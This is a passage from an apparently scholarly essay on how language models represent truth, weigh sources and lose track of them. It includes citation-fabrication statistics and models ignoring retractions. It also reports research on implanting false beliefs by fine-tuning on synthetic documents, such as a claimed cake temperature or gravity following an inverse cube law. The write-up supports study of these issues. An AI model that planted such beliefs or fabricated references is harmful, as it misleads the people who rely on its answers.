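Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent only what people might appropriately write. He draws on work in the philosophy of science about what makes a map or a scientific model represent one thing and not another, and concludes that norms of appropriate use decide this. Resemblance can't be required, because a bad map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intention can't settle what a map represents either, because someone who uses that map to find her way around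 Brussels is misusing it.

He then considers a model that completes "Venus is a" with "planet". He argues that the output represents the English word, not a kind of astronomical object, for three reasons: tokens are often fragments, such as the "es" in "und-es-ired", that correspond to nothing in the world; the training data consist of texts; and the makers call these systems models of language. He concludes that a model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, and that a conversation with a chatbot is a game of make-believe in which the user imagines such a text. The text can become real if a person adopts it, much as an engineer's imagined bridge becomes real when someone builds it. Ruyant notes that Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

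The argument from tokens seems to prove too much, since the letters in a human sentence don't correspond to parts of the world either, and people still write about planets. Training on text also doesn't imply that a model represents only text. A historian of Rome works largely from texts too, and what she learns is about Rome. The appeal to norms is stronger, but it may count against Ruyant once post-training begins. Developers reward true answers and publish scores for factual accuracy, and Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate. If norms of use decide what a model represents, a norm of giving true answers about Australia is a reason to say that the answers represent Australia. Ruyant would reply that vendors are encouraging misuse. His account fits a model that has only been pretrained better than it fits a finished chatbot.

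### Truth and common opinion inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a network to see whether it distinguishes what is true from what people commonly say. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark recorded the internal activity of Llama models as they processed simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country. True and false statements fell into separate groups, and a direction that separated them on one topic often did so on others. When the researchers pushed the activity along this direction, the model tended to treat false statements as true. They also found that the probability of the text alone did not explain the direction.

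Marks and Tegmark included negated statements because Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier probes failed on them. Marks and Tegmark's directions transferred better when derived from statements together with their negations. More recent results are mixed. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues used a model's internal activity to classify its answers as correct or incorrect, and found that a classifier that worked on one kind of task generally failed on another. If the model had a single sense of truth, the classifier should have transferred more easily.

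Tracking truth could help a network predict text, even though the loss formula has no term for truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small network on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and later began to separate true from false statements internally, which helped it predict what came next.

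A network that registers whether one statement on a page is true can predict the next one better. Suppose that half the pages in a corpus are carefully written and 95% of their statements are true, while the other half are carelessly written and only 60% are true. If the first statement on a page is true, the chance that the next one is true is about 81%. If the first is false, the chance is about 64%.

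However, the network can evaluate "Canberra is the capital of Australia" only by comparing it with what other pages say. If the corpus consistently gave Sydney as the capital, the statement would look like a careless error, and a truth direction would probably group it with falsehoods. Most experiments can't rule out this explanation, because they use facts on which the corpus is mostly right. A better test would use claims that most writers get wrong and a careful minority gets right.

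Mácha (2026) argues on philosophical grounds in *Language Without Propositions* that current models do not internally represent propositions as true or false, and that this best explains why they make things up. The probing experiments make it hard to say that nothing inside a network corresponds to the difference between true and false. But a direction in a network's activations that separates true from false simple sentences about cities is much less than a general grasp of truth, which should also work for negated sentences and across tasks.

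Even a network that tracked only what careful writers agree on would resemble people in one way. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, Owain points out that many people can state Fermat's Last Theorem but few have been through the proof. Most people who believe the theorem have no grounds except that mathematicians say it is true. They can still imagine that all the mathematicians are mistaken, but it is unclear whether anything in a pretrained network corresponds to that thought.

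## Whether training gives more weight to reliable sources

People who take Fermat's Last Theorem on mathematicians' word would not have believed a stranger on a bus who claimed to have a proof. A language model might be similarly selective if training gave more weight to what mathematicians wrote than to what strangers did. That would come close to the monitoring that reductionists such as Fricker require. It would also matter to anti-reductionists, who expect default trust to give way to evidence that a source is unreliable.

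The loss formula contains no term for the source of a text. A bad source therefore gets less weight only if the network has learned to discount it or developers have kept it out of the corpus.

A network can tell sources apart without discounting any of them. Half of the earlier 100 documents about the capital of Australia might come from an encyclopedia, with 49 naming Canberra and one naming Sydney. The other half might come from a quiz forum, with 41 naming Canberra and 9 naming Sydney. A network that recognises the two styles can lower its average loss from 0.325 to 0.285 nats by giving Sydney a probability of 0.02 in encyclopedia pages and 0.18 in forum pages. It has then learned what each source tends to say, but the lower loss doesn't determine its answer to a question written in neither style. The network discounts the forum only if the forum's claims have less influence on its answers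 elsewhere.

### Random tags and made-up names

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave what they believe is the first clear demonstration that ordinary training can lead a model to give less weight to unreliable sources. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), by training it further on a small, specially made dataset. The dataset contained facts about 4,000 famous people, and they replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases.

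A definition in this dataset looks like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands in for a source. The tags were random strings, so the model could not have learned in pretraining which ones to trust.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of the aliases and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. If a definition with that tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag never agreed with the answers. One might identify abc as Socrates, while the answer to where abc lived was the UK.

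In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. The data didn't show whether any particular definition was right. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable one. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

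The training loss was nearly the same for definitions with either tag, so the model had learned to predict the unreliable source's statements about as well. But it relied on them less, just as Ines relies less on the website that was wrong about Sydney.

The effect first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect a conflict between a definition and an answer only if it has already learned, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also depended on word order, which would be odd in a human hearer remembering that a witness was a liar. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the name came before the alias, the model learned very little from the definitions at all. This fits the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained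 on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

In another version, the researchers made the tags less informative. When a tag gave no information about whether a definition was right, the model ignored it. When the tags were right about 95% of the people, however, the model relied more on a wrong definition from the usually reliable source than on a correct one from the usually unreliable source. The model had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definition, so the source's reputation outweighed a rebutting defeater.

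One result remains unexplained. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. Default trust, meaning belief in any source without a bad record, doesn't explain this, because the model should then have done equally well with both tags. When the researchers ran both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, so the order of training seems to matter.

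Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked whether the model retrieves the source when it answers. In the standard setup, a probe of the model's internal activity during a question could not detect which tag had introduced the alias, so the discounting probably happened when the model learned the definition, not when it recalled it. They found some evidence for how this could work, though they do not claim to have a full explanation. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction closer to the one that learning the matching answers would have produced.

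### Agreement with the rest of the corpus

In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data. Such agreement is the only evidence of reliability available to a text-only network, and it is a good guide to truth only if the rest of the corpus is mostly right.

Suppose that a careful source is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a careless one 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent of everyone else's. On ordinary subjects, where the other text is right 90% of the time, the careful source agrees with it in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases, and the careless one in 66%. On a subject where most people are mistaken, and the other text is right only 20% of the time, the careful source agrees with it in 23% of cases and the careless one in 38%. A network that weighted sources by their agreement with other text on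 that subject would therefore give more weight to the careless one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention this danger themselves. They warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could give each other enough support to look reliable.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results, including similar ones by Berglund and colleagues (2023), as inference to the best explanation. On this reading, the network infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why other text confirms what the source says. This resembles Shogenji's way of checking weather reports against a snowy roof, except that the network can check a source only against other text.

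### Which false claims take hold

Random tags are very unlike real documents, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their reliance on toy datasets as a limitation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much more realistic text in *Believe It or Not*. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and academic papers, as if some false claim were true. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested 24 false claims this way, usually one at a time, to see whether the model would treat them like what it learned in pretraining.

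One implanted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had really taken this in should apply it without being asked about it, such as when writing software for an oven or estimating how quickly a bakery's ovens wear out. Models passed tests of this kind for most of the implanted claims. They also mostly kept the claims when the researchers told them they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and when a second model argued against the claim over four turns. More time to think made little difference, although the researchers did not go beyond 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

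The results depended mainly on how plausible the claim was. For the last column of the table, the researchers trained probes to look for any consistent difference between the implanted falsehoods and true statements inside a smaller model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could probes tell it from a truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No, for all such claims |
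| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | No, for three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also point out that a probe may detect something other than disbelief, such as the unusual number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

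A network can evidently resist a claim that conflicts with much of what it has learned, even though each document pushes it toward that claim. The apparent standing of the source, however, had almost no effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented, or missing, and the model learned the false claims equally well in all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some of the results, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

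These experiments did not include a source with a reputation for being unreliable. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Negation Neglect*, which found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes the models believe it. According to Ars Technica's report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents supposedly came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 2024 Olympic 100 metres. Models trained on documents denying it still predicted that he would beat a decent amateur runner "by a massive margin". Adding the correct fact, that Noah Lyles won the gold, helped more than the other results might suggest, but models still expressed the false beliefs about 40% of the time on average.

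Fine-tuning therefore seems somewhat sensitive to evidence against a claim (rebutting defeaters) and much less sensitive to evidence against its source (undercutting defeaters). A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Negation Neglect* suggests this may be because pretraining text contains a lot about things being labelled "fake news", so a network may do better by not taking such labels at face value. This is a conjecture, but it could be right, since people often attach the label to true reports they dislike.

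Slocum and colleagues found that the more plausible falsehoods usually took hold after a model was trained on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Five million tokens is 0.0005% of a trillion-token corpus. This comparison exaggerates the danger to pretraining, because the model was trained on these documents close together at the end, with little later text to correct them. But it does show that a false claim can take hold without making up a large share of a model's training text.

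Variety mattered as well as quantity. When the documents were all paraphrases of one text, the model could repeat the claim if asked directly, but it applied the claim much more widely when the documents were of many different kinds. These thousands of articles, papers and textbooks all came from one program following one description of an imaginary world. By the earlier calculation about copies, they should have counted as roughly one witness, which is much weaker evidence than agreement among thousands of separate writers.

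### Labels on training documents

A reader can usually tell from the top of the page whether a text comes from a newspaper or a forum. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that models generally learn from documents without this information. A model then has to infer the kind of source from the writing, and a convincing imitation of a medical journal may look much like a real one.

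Developers could put this information back by placing a label, such as the web address, at the start of each document. Like a withdrawal notice at the top of a page, a label there can affect what the network learns from the whole document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string in front of the useful documents in their training data. The model then answered questions about those documents better. Documents counted as useful based on how often the data covered their subject, not on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label can direct learning toward the truth.

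Ahdritz and Kleiman cite other work that uses labels, including a 2025 paper by Tianyu Gao and colleagues which reports that labels speed up pretraining. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe the models from this work as small proofs of concept, but they think larger models trained with labels might become better at judging sources.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show how strongly a model can come to depend on a label. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document began with a tag containing a claim, and the rest of the document assumed that the claim was true. They then put new false claims in the same tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model answered as if the claim were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on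 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. They also included some true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

A network can learn to treat whatever follows a label as true, and Krasheninnikov's experiment suggests that it can also learn to rely on such text less, but the label alone doesn't teach it to do either. A web address helps a network discount an unreliable site only if the rest of the corpus shows that the site is unreliable. Even then, the network may just learn to imitate the site more accurately when given its address.

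### Choosing what the model reads

Developers can remove bad pages before training, rather than wait for a network to learn to discount them. This is called quality filtering. Simple rules discard pages that are very short or full of repeated lines. Developers may also train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on examples of good writing, and then keep only the web pages that resemble those examples. They also add sources they have selected themselves. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists code repositories, digitised books and academic papers among these sources. Developers can train a network on some of them more than once.

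Suppose 1,000 pages state the dose of a drug. Half are careful, and 95% of those are right. The other half are careless, and 60% of those are right. If the network cannot tell the two kinds apart, it will learn to give the right dose a probability of about 0.78. Now suppose a filter keeps 90% of the careful pages and 30% of the careless ones. Of the 600 pages left, about 86% are right. If the developers then show the network each remaining careful page twice, the share rises to 90%. The network becomes more accurate without judging the sources itself, because its developers gave more weight to the careful pages.

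Filtering gives more weight to reliable sources only to the extent that the filter can identify careful pages. A classifier scores the writing rather than the accuracy of, say, a drug dose, so it passes polished mistakes and may also reject a clumsy but accurate post by a nurse. Filters can also remove the writing of whole groups of people. Every claim on a page that passes influences the network, including the wrong ones.

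Whether filtering makes the model's beliefs more justified depends on whose judgment counts. A reliabilist can include the filter in the process that produced the answer, and Goldberg's account of children would allow this too. Fricker requires the hearer to do the monitoring, but here the hearer is the model, and the developers filter the text before the model is trained on it.

### Weighing sources in a prompt

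Finished models do show some judgment about sources in their prompts, the text they receive when someone uses them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one point about a fictional person, building or other subject, such as someone's nationality. The researchers made up the sources as well, so the models could not rely on anything they already knew about them. They measured how much naming the sources changed the model's choice:

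preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

A positive value means the source for answer A carried more weight than the source for the other answer. Across 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers, which is sensible for only some subjects.

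Repetition reversed these preferences. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, against a single table from a government agency, every model switched to the user's answer. The average shift was 30 percentage points, and it was 34 points when the two tables came from different users. When the prompt named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government agency's answer. Repeating the table therefore affected the models' answers much more than adding a second source did.

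Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and added an instruction about credibility. This combination worked better, removing 79% of the effect of repetition in one comparison. The models had to choose an option immediately, so the study doesn't show how they would do if they could reason first.

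Ahdritz and Kleiman did allow some models to reason. Their SMeL Test gives a model documents about fictional subjects, written in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. Each document has a web address, and the instructions tell the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often five models failed when the bad source was 4chan.

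| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4chan has the answer, so the model should decline | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Britannica and 4chan disagree, so the model should follow Britannica | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The model should write a summary without using 4chan | 45.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 40.7% |

The last three models, which reason before answering, were very good at choosing the reliable source when it contradicted the bad one. But four of the five models repeated what 4chan said almost every time when they had no good source to compare it with. Rejecting a lone unreliable source is the case that matters most to Fricker. All five models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked. In one case, Gemini's reasoning identified a piece of fan fiction as not being a factual source, but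 its summary still included a grant programme from the story. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these figures may not apply to them.

### Why careful reading does not show careful learning

A model that favors Britannica over 4chan in a prompt may not have given Britannica more weight in training. The prompt contains both documents and their web addresses, so the model can compare them before it answers. In pretraining, the two documents may be billions of tokens apart. When the network reaches the 4chan post, all it retains from Britannica is a slight effect on its parameters.

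A network also cannot discount unreliable sources at the start of training, because it has not yet learned from the corpus that encyclopedias are more reliable than anonymous forums. Later training may correct what it picked up then, but a finished model's ability to judge reliability is no evidence of how it weighted sources during the first trillion words.

Schuster and colleagues suppose that models pick up people's views about credibility from their training data, so the preference may not come from any record of accuracy either. A model could learn that people regard government statistics as trustworthy without giving those statistics extra weight during training.

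Experiments that present the same kind of claim both in a prompt and through fine-tuning support the distinction. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive wording they could find, the model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. It usually kept the same claims under challenge if it had learned them through fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an unmodified model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt, whereas a model fine-tuned on a false claim presented it as its own knowledge.

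The closest comparison between prompting and fine-tuning involves two versions of one model. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models Schuster and colleagues tested, gave more weight to answers with a named source than to answers without one when both appeared in its prompt. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, it learned false claims equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions or nobody. The experiments differ in other ways, most importantly in that the prompts contained conflicting answers while the fine-tuning documents all agreed. A fairer test would fine-tune one model on conflicting documents from good and bad sources, then give it the same documents in a prompt.

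## What is lost when the source is forgotten

When a model answers using a document in its prompt, the document's web address is there alongside its claims. After training on the same document, the model may be able to state a claim from it but not say where the claim appeared. Similarly, people often know that the heart has four chambers but can't remember whether they learned it from a teacher, a book or a television programme.

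### Remembering the fact but not the speaker

Source amnesia is the extreme form of this. In 1984 the psychologists Daniel Schacter, Joanne Harbluk and Donald McLachlan told patients with memory disorders made-up facts about people. Later, the patients could sometimes repeat a fact without remembering that an experimenter had told it to them.

Healthy people lose track of sources too. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that memories don't usually carry a label for where they came from. People work out the source when they recall something, using clues such as how vividly they can picture the occasion. If Ines can hear her father's voice when she thinks of the platypus, she will credit him. She may also credit an encyclopedia with something a friend told her, because it sounds like the kind of thing an encyclopedia would contain.

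### Forgotten evidence

Alvin Goldman gives the standard philosophical case in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Sally read in the science section of a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and her belief seems justified. Now suppose she read it in a tabloid she had no reason to trust, and forgot that too. Goldman thinks her belief is then unjustified, even if her present state of mind is the same in both cases. He concludes that justification depends partly on a belief's history.

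This fits the view that memory preserves whatever justification a belief had when the person formed it, until a defeater arises. Burge holds something similar about entitlement. The view explains why people don't lose most of their knowledge as they forget its sources. It also has the awkward result that Sally can't tell whether her own belief is justified.

Other philosophers, including Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, look for a belief's support in the evidence the believer has now. Sally confidently remembers the claim about broccoli and knows that her memory is usually right about such things, so on this view she is equally reasonable in both versions. But then it seems Sally could make a belief she got from a tabloid more reasonable just by forgetting the tabloid, which is hard to accept.

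Gilbert Harman pointed out in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of their reasons for believing things and would clutter their minds if they tried. If they had to drop every belief whose reasons they had forgotten, they would lose nearly all their beliefs. Harman proposed a weaker rule, that people should give up a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were no good. Someone who has forgotten her reasons can't apply this rule when a source turns out to be bad, because she doesn't know it was her source. Harman accepts that she may reasonably keep the belief.

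### How training mixes sources

Sally forgot one article, whereas a network's answer to a simple question may depend on thousands of documents that all adjusted the same weights. At the end of training,

final weights = initial weights + change from document 1 + change from document 2 + …

The probability a model learns for a claim doesn't show which documents contributed to it. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia could have ended up with the same probability if a different 90 documents had named it. The training loss doesn't generally reward the network for keeping a fact together with the document it came from.

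A model learns a source more easily when other text mentions it. Many pages that explain natural selection also name *On the Origin of Species*, so a model can learn the title the way it learns other facts that people often write down, even if its developers left the book out of the corpus.

Individual documents leave faint traces. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, compares a language model to a palimpsest, a page that has been erased and reused but still shows older writing. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained OLMo-2 7B once on a particular text. Its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 as training continued on other text. Later documents leave stronger traces than earlier ones, and Potts and his colleagues use this to test whether one model derives from another. They compare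 the order of the original model's training documents with the probabilities that the suspected derivative gives them. The test needs a list of those documents, and it shows that a model was trained on them but not which document a given fact came from.

### References from memory

Reynolds expects training to lose exact identifiers and the names of sources, which make up most of a reference, but models still produce references when asked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues, who hid the citations in 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to supply them from memory. Only 64–68% of the references the models gave were to real papers. Those papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers originally cited.

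A language model seems to cite much more accurately when the topic or paper is well known. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. When it attached a digital identifier to an invented reference, the identifier usually belonged to a real but unrelated article. To a network, a title that appears in thousands of bibliographies is like any other widely repeated fact, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Niimi that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count.

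Tests of newer models disagree widely:

- *GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14% (DeepSeek) and 95% (Hunyuan) of the citations from 13 models were invalid, with GPT-5 at 51%.
- *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found between 11% (GPT-5-mini) and 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) across ten models.
- *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* put fabrication at 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics, using the default version of the chatbot. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

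The gap between 51% and 7% for closely related systems suggests that the subject, the prompt and access to the web affect the rate as much as the model does. A model can also lower its rate by offering fewer references. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555, while eight of the other models gave between 5,393 and 9,117 for the same prompts. *GhostCite* found that web search had no consistent effect on the rate.

Even a correct reference doesn't show that the model has remembered where it learned a claim. It may have learned the claim from textbooks and blog posts, then supplied the famous paper that people usually cite for it. Students do this too when they copy a reference from someone else's bibliography.

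### Training a model to name its source

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to cite the document a fact came from. They invented 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several fictitious people, and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the surnames of the people in it. The document that says Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, for example, is "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. They tested it on the other half.

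When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite correctly on the test documents. With the identifier at the end, the model had learned to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those, or about 42% of all questions (0.888 × 0.473). A software constraint stopped the model from inventing identifiers, so this test could not produce fabricated citations.

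Each of these facts came from only one document, which is rarely true of facts on the web. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic text, including Wikipedia pages, ordinary web pages and scientific papers. Its simpler method, passive indexing, adds a document's title to the end of each chunk of its text. Active indexing also trains the model on generated questions and answers, in which it must recall facts from a title or a title from facts. This generated text was about seven times as long as the original documents. The table shows the percentage of correct citations for a model with 7 billion parameters and for GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

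| Source of the answers | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers, but none of its citations matched the right paper. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4.1 also did the grading and its citations were not restricted to real titles. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite correctly because their titles are usually the names of the things people ask about.

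In a separate test on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues compared recognising a text with citing it. After extra repetition, a passively trained model could name the document 74.6% of the time when given the full text, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and its own answer. Active indexing raised these figures to 95.2% and 54.2%. The model was still right about 40% of the time when many other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the correct title did, so it was not just guessing from the wording.

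A model that can name the source of a fact has something like a person's memory for sources. It works out the title from the fact when it answers, but according to *Source Monitoring*, people work out their sources too. The experiments measured whether models could name a source, so they don't show whether a model would stop making a claim after learning that its source was bad. For a fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the capital of Australia, naming one document would be like a person naming one of the many people who have told them that Paris is in France.

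### Finding a matching document

Another approach searches the training corpus without changing the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool searches 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for word-for-word matches with a model's answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user can open training documents that contain those words and, for most of those from pretraining, find the address of the original web page. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a page as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

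Word-for-word matching also fails on rewritten text. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), when the names in longer pieces of code had changed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) looked for documents that support an answer even if the wording differs. They trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and their variants, asked questions about the articles, and trained a separate program to rank documents by how likely they were to support each answer. Some documents were decoys that covered the right topic but lacked the relevant fact. A supporting document appeared in the program's top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search.

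Suppose Ines can't remember where she read something, and a librarian finds the same claim in a magazine. She can check the magazine, but she may never have read it. OLMoTrace improves on the librarian by searching only text from the model's own training, but it can't show that the model learned the fact from that page rather than another. The tool also helps only if somebody uses it, whereas if Ines remembered her source, she could change her mind as soon as she heard it was unreliable.

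### The forged cheetah

Retractions, in which a journal withdraws an article it has published, are the clearest case of bad news about a source. In 2012 a journal retracted an article about *Acinonyx kurteni*, supposedly the earliest known species of cheetah, because the only fossil was a forgery.

Suppose Ines read the article when it came out. If she remembers it, news of the retraction undercuts her source and she can drop the claim. If she has forgotten it, she won't connect a notice that gives only its title and authors with her belief in the species, and by Harman's rule she may reasonably keep that belief. A notice that says the fossil was forged would alert her whether or not she remembers the article, because it mentions the claim.

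Suppose that a corpus has 100 pages containing the claim that *A. kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, and 20 notices that give only the article's title and the fact that it was retracted. The notices train the network to predict "retracted" near the title. They don't contain the sentence about the earliest cheetah, so the network can reach its lowest loss on that sentence by giving *A. kurteni* a probability close to 1. The notices don't lower this probability, whereas the ten pages that named Sydney lowered Canberra's to 0.9.

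In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to assess 217 well-known articles that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of these may have been right, since a retraction doesn't prove a claim false, but the model called a claim false only 1.1% of the time.

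Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models recognise retractions directly, rather than through their assessments of quality. Thelwall gave three open models, working offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent articles retracted well before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three recognised the same 14 articles, when chance would predict fewer than one, and they hardly ever called a sound article retracted, so they had learned something about retractions. But the reasons they gave were usually wrong. Thelwall suggests that models either forget most retractions or store them in a way that rarely connects with an article's title and abstract.

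A model sometimes extends a retraction to papers that were never retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a test of 21 chatbots that included papers by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist who has had a very large number of papers retracted. On average the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of other authors' sound papers. They seem to have associated retraction more strongly with Boldt than with particular articles. Some suspicion of his other work is reasonable, but readers still need to know which papers the journals withdrew.

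Tools that can look things up also have trouble with retracted articles. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles, and three tools designed for research did so for none.

Developers could instead try to remove a retracted claim from the weights. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested this on 141 claims from retracted papers in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims and trained models to stop giving the answers to one set. With one method, OLMo-3-7B's score on that set fell from 88% to 45%, but its score on the other fell only from 85% to 78%, so the training had mostly suppressed particular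 wordings. Another method worked on both sets with Llama 3 8B, but also cut its score on a general knowledge test from 65% to 51%. Both methods required the researchers to specify which claims came from the retracted papers.

### Which theories can tolerate forgetting

Forgetting the source matters most on the assurance view, because Ines can pass a challenge about the rain back to her mother only if she remembers who told her. Likewise, a model that can't identify who made a claim can't refer a challenger to that person.

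On Fricker's version of reductionism, Ines can forget the speaker and still be justified, provided that she assessed him at the time and her memory preserves that justification. A network that never assessed its sources has no such justification to preserve. A reductionist who looks for present support might instead accept the network's good record on similar questions. But a good record on fossils would support the claim about the forged cheetah as much as it would support any true claim about cheetahs.

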